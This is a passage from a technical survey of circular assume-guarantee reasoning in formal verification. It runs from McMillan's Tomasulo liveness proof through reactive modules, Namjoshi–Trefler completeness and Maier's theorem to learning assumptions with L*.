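A year earlier, McMillan (1998) had proved in *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking* that such a processor computes the right values. For 16 registers, 16 stations and 32-bit data, the checks took 92 seconds on a 266 MHz Pentium II. One statement about pairs of stations had 8,192 instances, one for each pair and each bit, but only two had to be checked because the stations were interchangeable, as were the bits. The work also exposed a design error in which the processor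 did not handle an instruction that arrived just as one of its operands was returning on the bus.

Correct values are only a safety property, though, and McMillan pointed out that a processor which always stalled would satisfy it. He wrote that his framework could not handle liveness, citing Abadi and Lamport. The 1999 paper removed this limitation. It proves two properties of every station:

- **Operand liveness:** if the station holds an instruction, the instruction's operands eventually arrive.
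- **Result liveness:** if the station holds an instruction, the result eventually returns and the station becomes free.

Each property depends on the other, since operands arrive only if other instructions produce results, and an instruction produces a result only if its operands arrive. This circular reasoning is sound because an instruction can wait only for instructions that entered the processor before it. *The circular compositional proof* (2003), a page from the tutorial for McMillan's model checker SMV, explains that if the waiting instruction is in its station at time *t*, the instruction it depends on must have been in a station at time *t* − 1 or earlier. The proof of operand liveness at time *t* therefore needs result liveness only up to *t* − 1.

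The proof of result liveness at time *t* may assume operand liveness up to and including *t*, because operand liveness comes first in the order. SMV records these choices as a graph with an arrow from each assumption to the property it helps to prove. It accepts a loop only if at least one of the loop's arrows has a one-step delay.

The whole proof consisted of five model-checking tasks with at most 20 state variables each, and took 3.2 seconds on a slightly slower computer. It holds for any number of registers, stations and execution units. To show that an operand arrives, for example, the checker considers one waiting station, one producing station and one register. With *n* stations and *n* registers there are *n*³ such combinations, but by symmetry only two need checking, one where the two stations are different and one where they are the same. The proof assumes that the circuits that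 allocate shared resources are fair, since otherwise they could pass over one station forever.

### Why this liveness argument is valid

The induction for safety properties relied on there being a first moment at which a process violated its guarantee, but a violation of "eventually 1" has no such moment. McMillan's proof also relies on a first bad step, but defines it differently.

At time *t*, "the operand eventually arrives" is a claim about the infinite rest of the run. No finite part of the run can show that the claim is false, but in any infinite run it is either true or false at time *t*. If it is ever false, there is an earliest time when it is false. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues (2015), in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, describe this as the difference between a property being false at a step and failing at that step. The induction is over the times when the processor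 takes on an obligation, and does not depend on when it meets that obligation.

Suppose *t* is the first time either liveness property is false, and an operand never arrives for an instruction in its station at time *t*. The instruction that should produce the operand was in its station at some earlier time, when result liveness was still true. Its result therefore eventually returns, and the waiting station copies it. So the operand does arrive, which contradicts the assumption.

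The same rule rejects the false argument that *c* and *d* both eventually become 1. At the first step there are no earlier steps to rely on, and the order lets at most one of the two claims assume the other at the current step. If "*c* eventually becomes 1" assumes "*d* eventually becomes 1", the claim about *d* must hold at the first step with no assumption about *c*. The process *d* := *c* cannot guarantee this, because *c* might stay at 0 forever. The rule accepts claims of the same form about the stations because every chain of waiting instructions leads back to one that is not waiting for any other, whereas the chain from *c* to *d* and back never ends.

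The same pattern occurs outside processors. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers can keep their clocks synchronised only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on this only if their clocks are synchronised. But synchronisation in round *t* depends on membership in round *t* − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round *t* − 2, so each property depends only on earlier rounds.

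Rushby also used PVS, a theorem prover, to check that the rule is sound. He defined temporal logic and the rule in PVS, then proved the rule by induction over the steps of a behaviour. The finished proof takes about ten lines, though his group's first attempt was long and difficult, and he had heard of others who spent months on a similar project without success. His theorem covers two components that each assume the other's property only at earlier steps. It therefore confirms the argument about time, including for liveness, but does not cover the ordering within a step that the Tomasulo proof also needs. Rushby noted that some correct systems cannot be verified with this rule.

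### One owner for every variable

In *Reactive Modules*, first published in 1996, Alur and Henzinger broke the circularity by separating inputs from outputs. In their model, each shared variable can be set by only one component. Other components can read the variable but must accept any value it takes, and every component must always have a possible next step.

Their circular rule compares the detailed designs of two components, *P*₁ and *P*₂, with simpler descriptions of what each should do, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. A design *implements* a description if the description allows everything the design can visibly do.

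- Premise 1: *P*₁ ∥ *Q*₂ implements *Q*₁.
- Premise 2: *Q*₁ ∥ *P*₂ implements *Q*₂.
- Conclusion: *P*₁ ∥ *P*₂ implements *Q*₁ ∥ *Q*₂.

Neither premise involves both detailed designs, so the checks are smaller. The rule is as circular as the unsound one, but the counterexample in which two unconstrained components both promise "*x* is always 0" no longer works, because only one component owns *x*. If the first component owns it, only *Q*₁ may restrict the values of *x*, and *Q*₂ must accept any value. Assuming *Q*₂ in premise 1 therefore doesn't rule out any value of *x*, so the premise is false if *P*₁ can set *x* to 5 while *Q*₁ requires 0.

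The soundness proof builds up a behaviour a few variables at a time. Suppose the behaviour so far fits both *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, and *P*₁ now sets *x*. Since *Q*₂ accepts any value of *x*, *P*₁ ∥ *Q*₂ allows the longer behaviour. By premise 1, *Q*₁ allows it too. When *P*₂ sets a variable, the same argument applies with premise 2.

This requires that the variables within a step can be set in some order. An output may depend on another component's output at the same step, but these dependencies must not form a loop, which rules out the two undelayed wires. A *Moore machine* is a component whose outputs depend only on its stored state, not on its current inputs. Moore machines therefore satisfy this condition as long as no two share an output.

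The condition also excludes some harmless circuits. Alur and Henzinger describe two latches that feed each other. A latch passes its input straight through when open and keeps its old value when closed. A clock signal opens one latch exactly when it closes the other, so there is never a real loop. The circuit is still excluded because the condition depends only on which variables might wait for which, and those dependencies form a cycle. A designer can get round this by splitting one clock cycle into several smaller steps and then treating them as a single step.

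Ishii (2024), in *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method*, gives a small example of the rule. A counter adds its input to a running total, and a delay feeds each total back to the counter as its next input. If the delay starts at 1, the totals are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each part guarantees that its output is never negative if its inputs are never negative. The rule combines these two guarantees to prove that the total is never negative.

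Ishii also shows what happens if a tool replaces two such components with plain implications of the form "if the inputs have been acceptable so far, the outputs are acceptable". Both inputs may then be unacceptable from the start, because each component may output anything once its input is unacceptable. The tool then reports an error that the real system cannot produce. This is a false alarm rather than a false proof, but it still prevents verification. Ishii thinks the theory of reactive modules remains underused, partly because it does not match the languages engineers use and partly because few automatic methods exist.

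Separating inputs from outputs is not enough to make circular proofs of liveness sound. Alur and Henzinger give a counterexample in which each component sets its variable to 1 infinitely often if the other does, but together they don't guarantee that either variable is set to 1 infinitely often. They fix this by removing the liveness requirements from *Q*₁ in premise 2. The first component's progress may then depend on the second's, but not the reverse. This would not work for the reservation stations, where either may have to wait for the other.

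### What splitting the check saved

In *You Assume, We Guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) applied the reactive-modules rule to Tomasulo's algorithm with four registers and four reservation stations. They measured the size of a check by the number of one-bit memory cells it involves, each of which doubles the number of possible states. The complete design had 67 cells, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ states, and the attempt to check it as a whole failed. They then split the proof into 11 smaller checks, all of which succeeded. The largest had 35 cells, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ states.

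These figures exclude the work of finding the right split, which the paper illustrates on a simpler processor with a three-stage pipeline. Checking the output circuit alone against its description, the natural first step, fails because nothing restricts the register values that the circuit reads. Adding the circuit that stores the registers does not help, because nothing restricts its inputs either. Henzinger and colleagues had to keep adding circuits until the check was as large as the one they had wanted to avoid.

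They solved the problem by writing short descriptions of three internal circuits. According to one, the pipeline's registers always contain what the specification's registers contained two steps earlier. With these descriptions as assumptions, every check was smaller than the original. The descriptions are auxiliary assertions, like the *h* of the non-circular rule, and a person had to invent them.

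### Accidental circles in industry

By 2015, many chip projects required model checking before a design could be approved. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at NVIDIA, Ikanos and the verification company Oski, report that engineers often replace McMillan's rule with a simpler one, checking each module while assuming that all the other modules' properties hold at every step. This is convenient because engineers don't have to maintain an order among perhaps hundreds of properties and can express the checks directly in the standard language for hardware assertions. But the simpler rule is unsound for liveness and can be unsound even for safety.

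A circular proof can go wrong when it contains a loop within a single step. Suppose module A drives a signal *f*, module B copies *f* to another signal *g* without delay, and engineers want to prove that *f* is always on. B has two properties: "*g* is on" and "if *f* is off, *g* is off". Together they imply that *f* is on, so when A is checked assuming both, it passes whatever it does with *f*. B also passes when *f* is assumed to be on, because *g* copies *f*. Verification tools warn about undelayed loops in circuits, but they gave no warning when the properties completed the loop.

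Another problem is that some tools discard behaviours that cannot continue, which can hide a bug. In one example, A sends packets to B, which stores them in a queue with eight places, and a four-bit counter tracks how many are waiting. A must never overfill the queue, and B must never remove a packet from an empty one. Suppose B has a bug and removes a packet when the counter is at 0. The counter wraps round to 15, which is more than 8, so it looks as if A has overfilled the queue. The check of B assumes that A never does this, so the behaviour with the bug cannot continue to the next step. These tools would discard it and report that B is correct.

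In effect, the tool used A's property at one step to dismiss B's failure at the step before. McMillan's rule never allows an assumption about a later step. Here the engineers can avoid the problem by rewording A's property as "when the counter is exactly 8, A does not send", which B's bug does not appear to violate.

The liveness example is a simplified version of a deadlock in a real design. Two modules, a master and a slave, communicate through AXI4, a standard interface between parts of a chip. The slave responds to the master's read and write requests, and a read response may have two halves. Each module keeps both kinds of response in one two-place queue and handles them in order. The slave sends the first half of a read response and then a write response, which fills the master's queue. Next in the slave's queue is another write response, followed by the second half of the read response.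 The master cannot accept that write response until it receives the second half of the read response, which the slave cannot send until the master accepts the write response.

The engineers wanted to prove that the master eventually accepts each write response and that the slave eventually completes each read response. Under the simpler rule, each module passes its check when the other's property is assumed, so the check misses the deadlock. Agarwal and colleagues then tried McMillan's rule. The master's property follows from the slave's property at earlier steps, but the slave's property does not follow even assuming both properties at all earlier steps and the master's at the current step. No choice of order can therefore produce a proof, which is correct because the system deadlocks.

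They also tried replacing "eventually" with a time limit, which turns both requirements into safety properties. When the master had 8 clock cycles to accept a write response, the slave's check failed if the slave had 11 cycles or fewer to complete a read response, and the master's check failed if the slave had 10 or more. At least one check therefore failed for every limit on the slave, and the same happened with other limits for the master. Engineers using the simpler rule would have seen that something was wrong even if they had never thought about circularity.

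## What circular rules cannot prove, 2000 to 2010

A sound rule proves only true properties, but it may not prove all of them. When a proof fails, an engineer needs to know whether the design is faulty or the rule is too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) showed that McMillan's rule and Abadi and Lamport's both fail on very small correct programs, and gave a circular rule that can prove every true property. Maier (2003) proved that no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional. The two results are compatible because they define "complete" differently.

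### Four tokens

In Namjoshi and Trefler's example, two programs juggle four tokens. *M*₁ has a left hand *l*₁ and a right hand *r*₁, *M*₂ has *l*₂ and *r*₂, and each variable is true when that hand holds a token. All four hands start full. At every step, each token moves one place round a ring:

- In *M*₁, *l*₁ takes the value *r*₂ had one step earlier, and *r*₁ takes the old value of *l*₁.
- In *M*₂, *l*₂ takes the old value of *r*₁, and *r*₂ takes the old value of *l*₂.

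Every hand passes on a token and receives one, so all four stay full. In particular, the pair satisfies "*l*₁ and *l*₂ always hold".

McMillan's rule cannot prove this from the two properties *l*₁ and *l*₂ alone. At least one of them, say *l*₁, has nothing before it in the order. The rule then checks *l*₁ on *M*₁ alone, assuming at most that both properties held at all earlier steps. But the next value of *l*₁ comes from *r*₂, which neither property restricts. For *M*₁ alone, *r*₂ is an input that might be false from the start, and then *l*₁ is false at the second step even though both properties held at the first. If *l*₂ comes first, its check fails in the same way, so no choice of order or assumptions works.

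The remedy is to prove more than one wants to know. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ added to the list, each property needs only one other, one step earlier:

| Property | Component checked | Assumption at earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| *l*₁ | *M*₁ | *r*₂ |
| *r*₁ | *M*₁ | *l*₁ |
| *l*₂ | *M*₂ | *r*₁ |
| *r*₂ | *M*₂ | *l*₂ |

All four checks succeed, and one can then drop *r*₁ and *r*₂ from the conclusion. They are auxiliary assertions, like the statement about sensor readings that connected the sensor to the fan controller. Ordinary induction can also require a stronger claim than the one being proved. For example, knowing only that the first *n* odd numbers add up to some perfect square does not show that the first *n* + 1 do too, but the induction works for the stronger claim that they add up to *n*².

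McMillan's users were always free to add properties to their list. An anonymous referee credited in the 2000 paper made the closely related point that McMillan's rule becomes complete once it allows auxiliary assertions. The example still shows that the properties one wants to prove may not be enough to prove one another.

Abadi and Lamport's theorem for implementing the parts of a design separately has a different gap, because the assumptions a user chooses must follow from the safety content of the components' specifications. Suppose one process repeatedly copies *y* into *x*, while another keeps setting *y* to 1 and may reset it to 0 only when *x* is 1. Both variables are therefore 1 infinitely often, as the specification requires. Proving this for *x* requires an assumption about *y*, because otherwise the first process might copy 0 forever. But "infinitely often 1" has no safety content,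 so the theorem allows no useful assumption about *y*, and the proof fails. It fails even though the reasoning is not circular, since the second process keeps setting *y* to 1 whatever *x* does.

### A rule with room for auxiliary assertions

Namjoshi and Trefler made auxiliary assertions part of the rule. The goal is to show that *g*₁ and *g*₂ hold at every step, where *g*₁ concerns the variables of *M*₁ and *g*₂ those of *M*₂. The user picks an assertion *h*₁ for *M*₁ to establish and an assertion *h*₂ for *M*₂, and then checks each component alone:

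- **Check of *M*₁:** if *h*₂ and *g*₂ held at all earlier steps, then *h*₁ holds now, and *g*₁ holds now if *h*₂ does.
- **Check of *M*₂:** if *h*₁ and *g*₁ held at all earlier steps, then *h*₂ holds now, and *g*₂ holds now if *h*₁ does.

In symbols, the first check is {*f*} *M*₁ {(*h*₂ and *g*₂) ▷ (*h*₁ and (if *h*₂ then *g*₁))}, where *f* is an assumption about the environment of the whole system. The second check is the same with subscripts 1 and 2 swapped.

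The soundness proof is an induction over steps. Suppose *h*₁, *h*₂, *g*₁ and *g*₂ all held at every step before step *k*.

1. The first check gives *h*₁ at step *k*, and the second gives *h*₂. Neither relies on the other at that step.
2. Since *h*₂ holds at step *k*, the first check also gives *g*₁. Since *h*₁ holds, the second gives *g*₂.

The first step has no earlier steps, so the same two lines also cover the base case of the induction. Within each step, the auxiliary assertions come before the goals, which prevents the same kind of loop as McMillan's order does.

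In the token example, *h*₁ is *r*₁ and *h*₂ is *r*₂. If *r*₂ has been true at all earlier steps, *M*₁ has received a token every time, so *l*₁ is true now. Since *l*₁ was also true one step ago, *r*₁ is true now. The check of *M*₂ is symmetric.

If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both "true", the rule becomes the basic two-component form of McMillan's rule. Namjoshi and Trefler report that his processor proof carries over unchanged. They also extend the rule to *n* components, each with one auxiliary assertion and one check. The check may assume that all the assertions and all the other components' goals held at earlier steps.

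### Why the shared interface is enough

The rule is complete, meaning that if *g*₁ and *g*₂ always hold in the joint system, some choice of *h*₁ and *h*₂ makes both checks succeed. If *f* mentions only variables that the two components share, *h*₁ and *h*₂ need not mention any others.

The reason is that *M*₁ can affect *M*₂ only through the shared variables. Checking *M*₂ therefore requires, at most, a description of the sequences of shared values that *M*₁ can take part in, whatever its private variables do. Namjoshi and Trefler use this description as *h*₁ and the corresponding description of *M*₂ as *h*₂. Any behaviour of *M*₁ that fits *h*₂ could then occur in the joint system, with suitable private values for *M*₂. Since *g*₁ always holds in the joint system, it must also hold in that behaviour. In the token example, assertions about *r*₁ and *r*₂ were enough because these variables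 are shared, while *l*₁ and *l*₂ are private.

This supports the common belief that components with a narrow interface are easier to verify separately, but it does not show that the assertions will be short. A component may use a few shared variables in such complicated ways that an exact description of that use is almost as complex as the component itself. In *Abstract Patterns of Compositional Reasoning*, Amla, Emerson and colleagues say that this worst case is unavoidable for their own complete rule and is another form of state explosion. They add that a component's external behaviour can be much simpler than its full behaviour, in which case the method saves work.

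Amla and colleagues' rule also handles liveness without a one-step lag. Its auxiliary assertions are simpler processes, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, that stand in for the real ones. The rule starts with the same two checks as Alur and Henzinger's, but these checks alone would accept the false argument about two processes that copy 0 back and forth. Suppose *Q*₁ requires *x* to be 1 infinitely often and *Q*₂ requires the same of *y*. Each check assumes one of these requirements, so neither covers the run in which both variables stay at 0.

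They therefore add a check for runs that both existing checks miss. For at least one of the two components, every behaviour that violates both *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ must either satisfy the overall goal or violate the goal's safety part. The other checks already show that the joint system never violates the safety part. The all-zero run is a behaviour of both components and meets neither condition, so the rule rejects the argument.

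### Turning a circular proof into a straight one

The non-circular rule is also complete, because a full description of *M*₁ always works as *h*. It can therefore prove everything that circular rules can. Namjoshi and Trefler showed how to translate a circular proof into a non-circular one, and vice versa.

Using the whole result of the first check, including its condition, as the *h* of the non-circular rule removes the circle. For the tokens, *h* is the statement "if *r*₂ and *l*₂ held at all earlier steps, then *r*₁ holds now, and *l*₁ holds now if *r*₂ does." *M*₁ guarantees this in any environment, because once the environment fails to supply a token, *h* holds at every later step whatever *M*₁ does. Assuming *h*, *M*₂ then guarantees that *l*₁ and *l*₂ always hold. The two checks no longer depend on each other in a circle, but the second still needs the step-by-step induction to combine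 *h* with what *M*₂ does.

A component that depends on its neighbours can therefore still come first in a non-circular proof, if its guarantee states what it needs from them. Translating a non-circular proof into a circular one is simpler, because it already has the form of a circular proof in which *M*₁ assumes nothing useful about *M*₂.

The conference version also estimates how much work translation adds. It takes the work of checking {*f*} *M* {*g*} to be the size of *M* times 2 to the power of the combined length of *f* and *g*. Removing the circularity at most roughly doubles the exponent and leaves the factor for the component's size unchanged. Namjoshi and Trefler call this efficient, and it is if the statements are short. By their bounds, the extra factor is 64 if *f* and the longer of the two goals are one symbol each, but nearly 17 million if that goal has ten symbols. These are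 upper bounds rather than running times, but they show one advantage of circular rules, which can keep the individual statements shorter. Circular rules also suit components that exchange signals back and forth, where designers already think of each side as relying on the other, but they don't remove the need for auxiliary assertions.

### Maier's theorem

Maier started from the obvious circular rule, in which the first component guarantees *p*₁ assuming *p*₂ and the second guarantees *p*₂ assuming *p*₁. Since that rule is unsound, it needs a side condition. Ideally, the condition would hold for exactly the pairs for which the conclusion is true.

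The condition "the two components together guarantee *p*₁ and *p*₂" does exactly this, but it is useless, because it is what one is trying to prove. Maier therefore also requires the rule to be *compositional*, meaning that one can apply it without ever considering both components together:

- No premise mentions both components.
- The side condition depends only on the answers to a fixed list of questions. Each question concerns one component and the properties, and has finitely many possible answers.

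Many known rules have this form. For Moore machines, the question is which variables a component sets, and the side condition compares the answers to check that no two components set the same variable. The restriction to finitely many answers matters because otherwise an answer could completely describe the component, and comparing two such answers would amount to checking the whole system.

Maier proved that a compositional circular rule cannot be both sound and complete. The proof uses a *fork*, a family of components that share a core of behaviours. Any two different members, running together, allow exactly the behaviours in that core.

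Maier builds a fork from strings of letters, but one can also be built from an alarm. For each number *i*, let component *Aᵢ* allow only two behaviours, one where the alarm never comes on and one where it comes on at step *i* and stays on. *A*₃ and *A*₇ together keep the alarm off, because neither allows the other's starting time, but two copies of *A*₃ can turn it on at step 3.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ both be "the alarm never comes on". Both premises hold for every pair, because each component trivially guarantees that the alarm never comes on if we assume it never does. The conclusion is true when the two numbers differ and false when they are the same, so the rule must accept *A*₃ with *A*₇ to be complete and reject *A*₃ with *A*₃ to be sound.

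Now suppose the side condition asks three yes-or-no questions about the second component. There are eight possible sets of answers, so at least two of the nine components *A*₁ to *A*₉ must give the same set. If these are *A*₃ and *A*₇, the side condition cannot tell the following pairs apart:

| First component | Second component | Does the alarm stay off? | What the side condition must do |
|---|---|---|---|
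| *A*₃ | *A*₇ | Yes | Accept |
| *A*₃ | *A*₃ | Not always | Reject |

Adding more questions does not solve the problem, because there are infinitely many alarm components and any fixed list of questions has only finitely many sets of answers. The theorem applies wherever such large forks exist, including among ordinary safety properties of any system with at least two possible states.

In each pair in the table, both components restrict the same signal, which may look artificial. Rules based on ownership, such as the one for Moore machines, do not allow this. They therefore exclude the safe pair along with the unsafe one, which makes them incomplete in the way the theorem predicts.

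### Two meanings of "complete"

Namjoshi and Trefler call a rule complete if every true conclusion can be proved with some choice of auxiliary assertions. Maier takes all the statements in the premises as fixed, and his definition requires the side condition to accept every case in which the premises and the conclusion are all true.

Maier (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, calls these *backward* and *forward* completeness. Someone reasoning backward starts from a goal and looks for premises that would establish it, while someone reasoning forward starts from established facts and works out what follows. In general, a rule can have either kind of completeness without the other.

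However, backward completeness implies forward completeness when a rule has no auxiliary assertions. Every statement in the premises then also appears in the conclusion, so someone working backward has nothing left to choose. If every true conclusion has a proof, the side condition must therefore hold in every true case. Maier's theorem rules out forward completeness for sound and compositional circular rules, so these rules need auxiliary assertions to be complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense.

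Their rule has these assertions, so it is consistent with the theorem. Amla and colleagues describe Maier's notion of completeness as non-standard. They also read his result as showing that rules complete in the usual sense must use auxiliary assertions.

The alarm example shows what the assertions contribute. To prove that *A*₃ and *A*₇ together keep the alarm off, let *h*₁ be "if the alarm is on, it came on at step 3", and let *h*₂ be "if the alarm is on, it came on at step 7". *A*₃ guarantees *h*₁ and *A*₇ guarantees *h*₂, each without relying on the other. An alarm that stays on cannot have come on at both steps, so it must be off. The assertions can include whatever number is relevant, while a fixed list of questions with finitely many answers cannot distinguish every number. But someone has to realise that the starting time is what matters. In this example, the assertions also describe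 the two components completely, so they don't make the check any smaller.

### When both properties fail at once

In his dissertation, Maier also looks for the least restrictive side condition that makes the circular rule sound. The argument about which process fails first has a gap, because both properties may fail at the same step. Maier says two properties *block* each other if the system has a run in which both hold up to some point and then both fail at the next step. His side condition, *non-blockingness*, requires that this never happens.

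This completes the argument for safety properties. Suppose a run of the system breaks at least one of the two properties, and consider the first step at which this happens. Non-blockingness ensures that the other property still holds at that step. But by one of the premises, the broken property must hold whenever the other does, which is a contradiction. With non-blockingness as its side condition, the circular rule is sound and both forward and backward complete.

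The rule is not compositional, however, because checking non-blockingness requires knowing what the components do together. The rule correctly accepts *A*₃ with *A*₇, since no joint run turns the alarm on. It correctly rejects two copies of *A*₃, which can turn the alarm on at step 3 and so break both properties at once. Maier also considers a version that is easier to check, which tests each component separately and accepts the pair if either passes. It is sound but rejects *A*₃ with *A*₇, because either one alone could turn the alarm on.

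Non-blockingness can also be undecidable. Maier shows that, in one very simple setting, testing it would require deciding whether an arbitrary computable set of numbers contains every number, which no algorithm can do.

Which desirable feature to give up depends on whether a model checker or a person does the checking. For model checkers, Maier thinks it reasonable to keep rules compositional and accept that they are incomplete, because state explosion is the main obstacle and people can add annotations when a proof fails. Someone writing a proof by hand might prefer a complete rule and simplify the system in other ways. Maier knew of no data on how well complete circular rules performed in practice.

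Adding auxiliary assertions avoids this choice but makes a proof harder to find. Even after someone has found suitable assertions, using them may take a lot of computation. Maier cites work by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi on what they call the assumption-explosion problem. For some temporal logics, checking a component against a guarantee takes only polynomial time when there is no assumption, but adding one makes the problem PSPACE-complete or harder. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so a long assumption can bring back the heavy computation that splitting the system was meant to avoid.

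## Finding the assumptions by machine, 2003 to 2025

All the rules described so far rely on a person to write the assumptions. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003), Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu gave this as the reason the method had seen little practical use, even though sound and complete rules had existed for decades. They showed that a computer can find an assumption by guessing one, checking it and using the way it fails to make a better guess. The evidence is mixed on whether this takes less work than checking the whole system.

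### Too strong, too weak and weakest

Cobleigh and colleagues use the non-circular rule but number the components the other way round, so *M*₁ needs the assumption *A*. Premise 1 is {*A*} *M*₁ {*P*}, where *P* is the property to be proved, and premise 2 is {true} *M*₂ {*A*}.

Premise 1 fails if *A* is too weak, like "never above 120" for the fan controller, and premise 2 fails if *A* is too strong, like "never above 50". Several assumptions may satisfy both premises. If the sensor never reported more than 80, for example, "never above 80", "never above 90" and "never above 100" would all work, since the fan is safe for readings up to 100.

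The upper limit of 100 depends only on the controller and the fan, not on the sensor. "Never above 100" is the controller's *weakest assumption*, the one that demands no more of the environment than it must. In general, an environment satisfies the weakest assumption of *M*₁ exactly when *M*₁ satisfies *P* in that environment. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu split this into two requirements. The assumption must be safe, meaning that it excludes every environment in which *M*₁ could violate *P*, and permissive, meaning that it excludes no others. Every finite-state component has a weakest assumption for every safety property, and an algorithm can construct it without knowing *M*₂. (The quotient, which belongs to the theory of contracts, extends this idea to a missing component.)

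If *M*₂ does not satisfy the weakest assumption, the system violates *P*. With a stronger assumption, *M*₂ can fail the check even though the system satisfies *P*. But the weakest assumption can be very large and is often unnecessary, because any assumption between what *M*₂ does and the weakest one completes the proof. Cobleigh and colleagues therefore aim for the weakest assumption but stop as soon as a guess settles whether the system satisfies *P*.

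### The learning loop

The guesses come from L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* reconstructs an unknown set of sequences from answers to questions about it, provided some finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states) can recognise the set. Here the sequences consist of actions at the interface between *M*₁ and *M*₂, and the unknown set is the weakest assumption.

Some of the questions are about single sequences. To answer one, a model checker runs *M*₁ in an environment that performs exactly that sequence, and looks for a violation of *P*. If there is none, the sequence belongs to the weakest assumption. Once L\* has enough answers, the loop proceeds as follows:

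1. L\* builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. This is the guess *A*.
2. The model checker tests premise 1. If it fails, *A* is too weak. L\* receives the sequence that led to the violation, which the next guess must exclude, and the loop returns to step 1.
3. If premise 1 holds, the model checker tests premise 2. If that holds too, *P* is proved.
4. If premise 2 fails, *M*₂ can perform a sequence that *A* forbids. The model checker runs *M*₁ on this sequence. If *M*₁ violates *P*, the system has a real error and the loop reports it. If not, *A* is too strong, and L\* receives the sequence as one that *A* should allow.

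The method never examines *M*₁ and *M*₂ running together. The loop always ends, because each guess has more states than the one before and none has more than the weakest assumption. If L\* reaches the weakest assumption, premise 1 holds by definition and any failure of premise 2 is a real error. The method covers only safety properties.

### Two guesses, then two more

The example in the 2003 paper is a channel with two components, Input and Output. Input repeats the actions *input*, *send*, *ack*, and Output repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*. They must perform *send* and *ack* together. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. Input needs an assumption, which may mention *send*, *output* and *ack*.

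L\* first learns that an *output* at the very start violates the property, while a single *send* or *ack* does not. The smallest automaton that fits has one state, which always allows *send* and *ack* and never allows *output*. This assumption is too weak because it lets Input perform *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, with no *output* between the two inputs. L\* then receives *send*, *ack*, the part of this sequence that the assumption can constrain.

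The second guess has two states. In the first, *ack* changes nothing and *send* leads to the second. In the second, either *output* or another *send* leads back to the first. Input can no longer receive an acknowledgement before the output happens, so premise 1 holds. The automaton also allows Output's cycle, so premise 2 holds and the proof is complete.

This guess is slightly wrong, because it treats a second *send* as cancelling the first and so forbids *send*, *send*, *output*. Premise 2 still holds, since Output never accepts two sends in a row. Cobleigh and colleagues then replace Output with a version that accepts any number of sends before it produces an output, and Premise 2 fails on that sequence. But Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so the sequence cannot cause a violation, and L\* must revise the assumption. Two guesses later, L\* reaches the weakest assumption,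 which has four states, and both premises hold.

### Does splitting save effort?

Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the loop on part of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. A direct check of two components searched 3,630 states. The loop showed that the property was false after four guesses, and its largest check covered 464 states. It used less memory than the direct check but took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5. The lower memory use matters only if it makes larger systems possible to verify.

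In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested whether assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than checking the whole system at once. They used two verification tools, LTSA and FLAVERS, on systems with repeated tasks, which they could enlarge by adding more tasks. They considered every way of dividing each system into two parts, which for ten components means 511 divisions. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. In a preliminary version of the study, they had written that this raised doubts about whether the method was useful.

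This is the strongest evidence against the method, because every division into two parts was tried, so a bad choice of division cannot explain the result. The evidence does not cover divisions into more than two parts, or proofs like McMillan's, in which a person supplied the intermediate properties and used symmetry to remove most of the cases.

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou, Cobleigh and colleagues, 2008) describes some earlier experiments more favourably. For most of 13 properties of two systems, a simulated gas station and a user interface called Chiron, learning did better than a whole-system check and needed only small assumptions. The two accounts are compatible, because if every added task doubles the number of states, using a tenth of the memory makes room for only about three more tasks.

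Păsăreanu and colleagues also made the assumptions smaller by including fewer actions in them. In one example, a server lets two clients take turns using a resource. Each client can request the resource, be granted it, be denied it or cancel, so the interface has eight actions. The assumption learned from all eight has eight states, but one that includes only grants and cancellations needs three. Leaving out too many actions causes false alarms. If the second client's cancellation is left out, a run in which that client gives up the resource before the first client receives it looks like two grants in a row. The improved loop therefore tests each alarm against the full interface and, if the alarm is false, adds some of the missing actions and tries again.

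The results were still uneven. For a gas station with five customers, the improved loop took 47 seconds and a whole-system check took 0.8 seconds. For one property of Chiron, the loop usually exceeded the 30-minute limit, while the whole-system check never needed more than two seconds. But for a model of Mars Exploration Rover flight software with six users competing for resources, the loop finished in 92 seconds using 47 MB of memory, while the whole-system check ran out of memory at 1 GB.

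### Learning two assumptions at once

A non-circular assumption has to cover everything that *M*₂ might do in any environment, including things it would never do next to *M*₁. A circular rule can leave these out. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, a thesis supervised by Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham with help from Păsăreanu, automated such a rule, apparently for the first time. It uses two assumptions, *g*₁ and *g*₂:

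- Premise 1: *M*₁ satisfies *g*₂ ▷ *g*₁.
- Premise 2: *M*₂ satisfies *g*₁ ▷ *g*₂.
- Premise 3: *g*₁ and *g*₂ together imply *P*.
- Conclusion: *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ satisfies *P*.

The symbol ▷ means nearly the same as in McMillan's rule, but applies to sequences of actions. Premise 1 means that if a sequence of *M*₁ satisfies *g*₂ up to its second-to-last action, it satisfies *g*₁ up to its last. By the same first-failure argument as before, the joint system always satisfies *g*₁ and *g*₂, and premise 3 then gives *P*. The rule is also complete, because the auxiliary assertions *g*₁ and *g*₂ may describe the components as fully as necessary.

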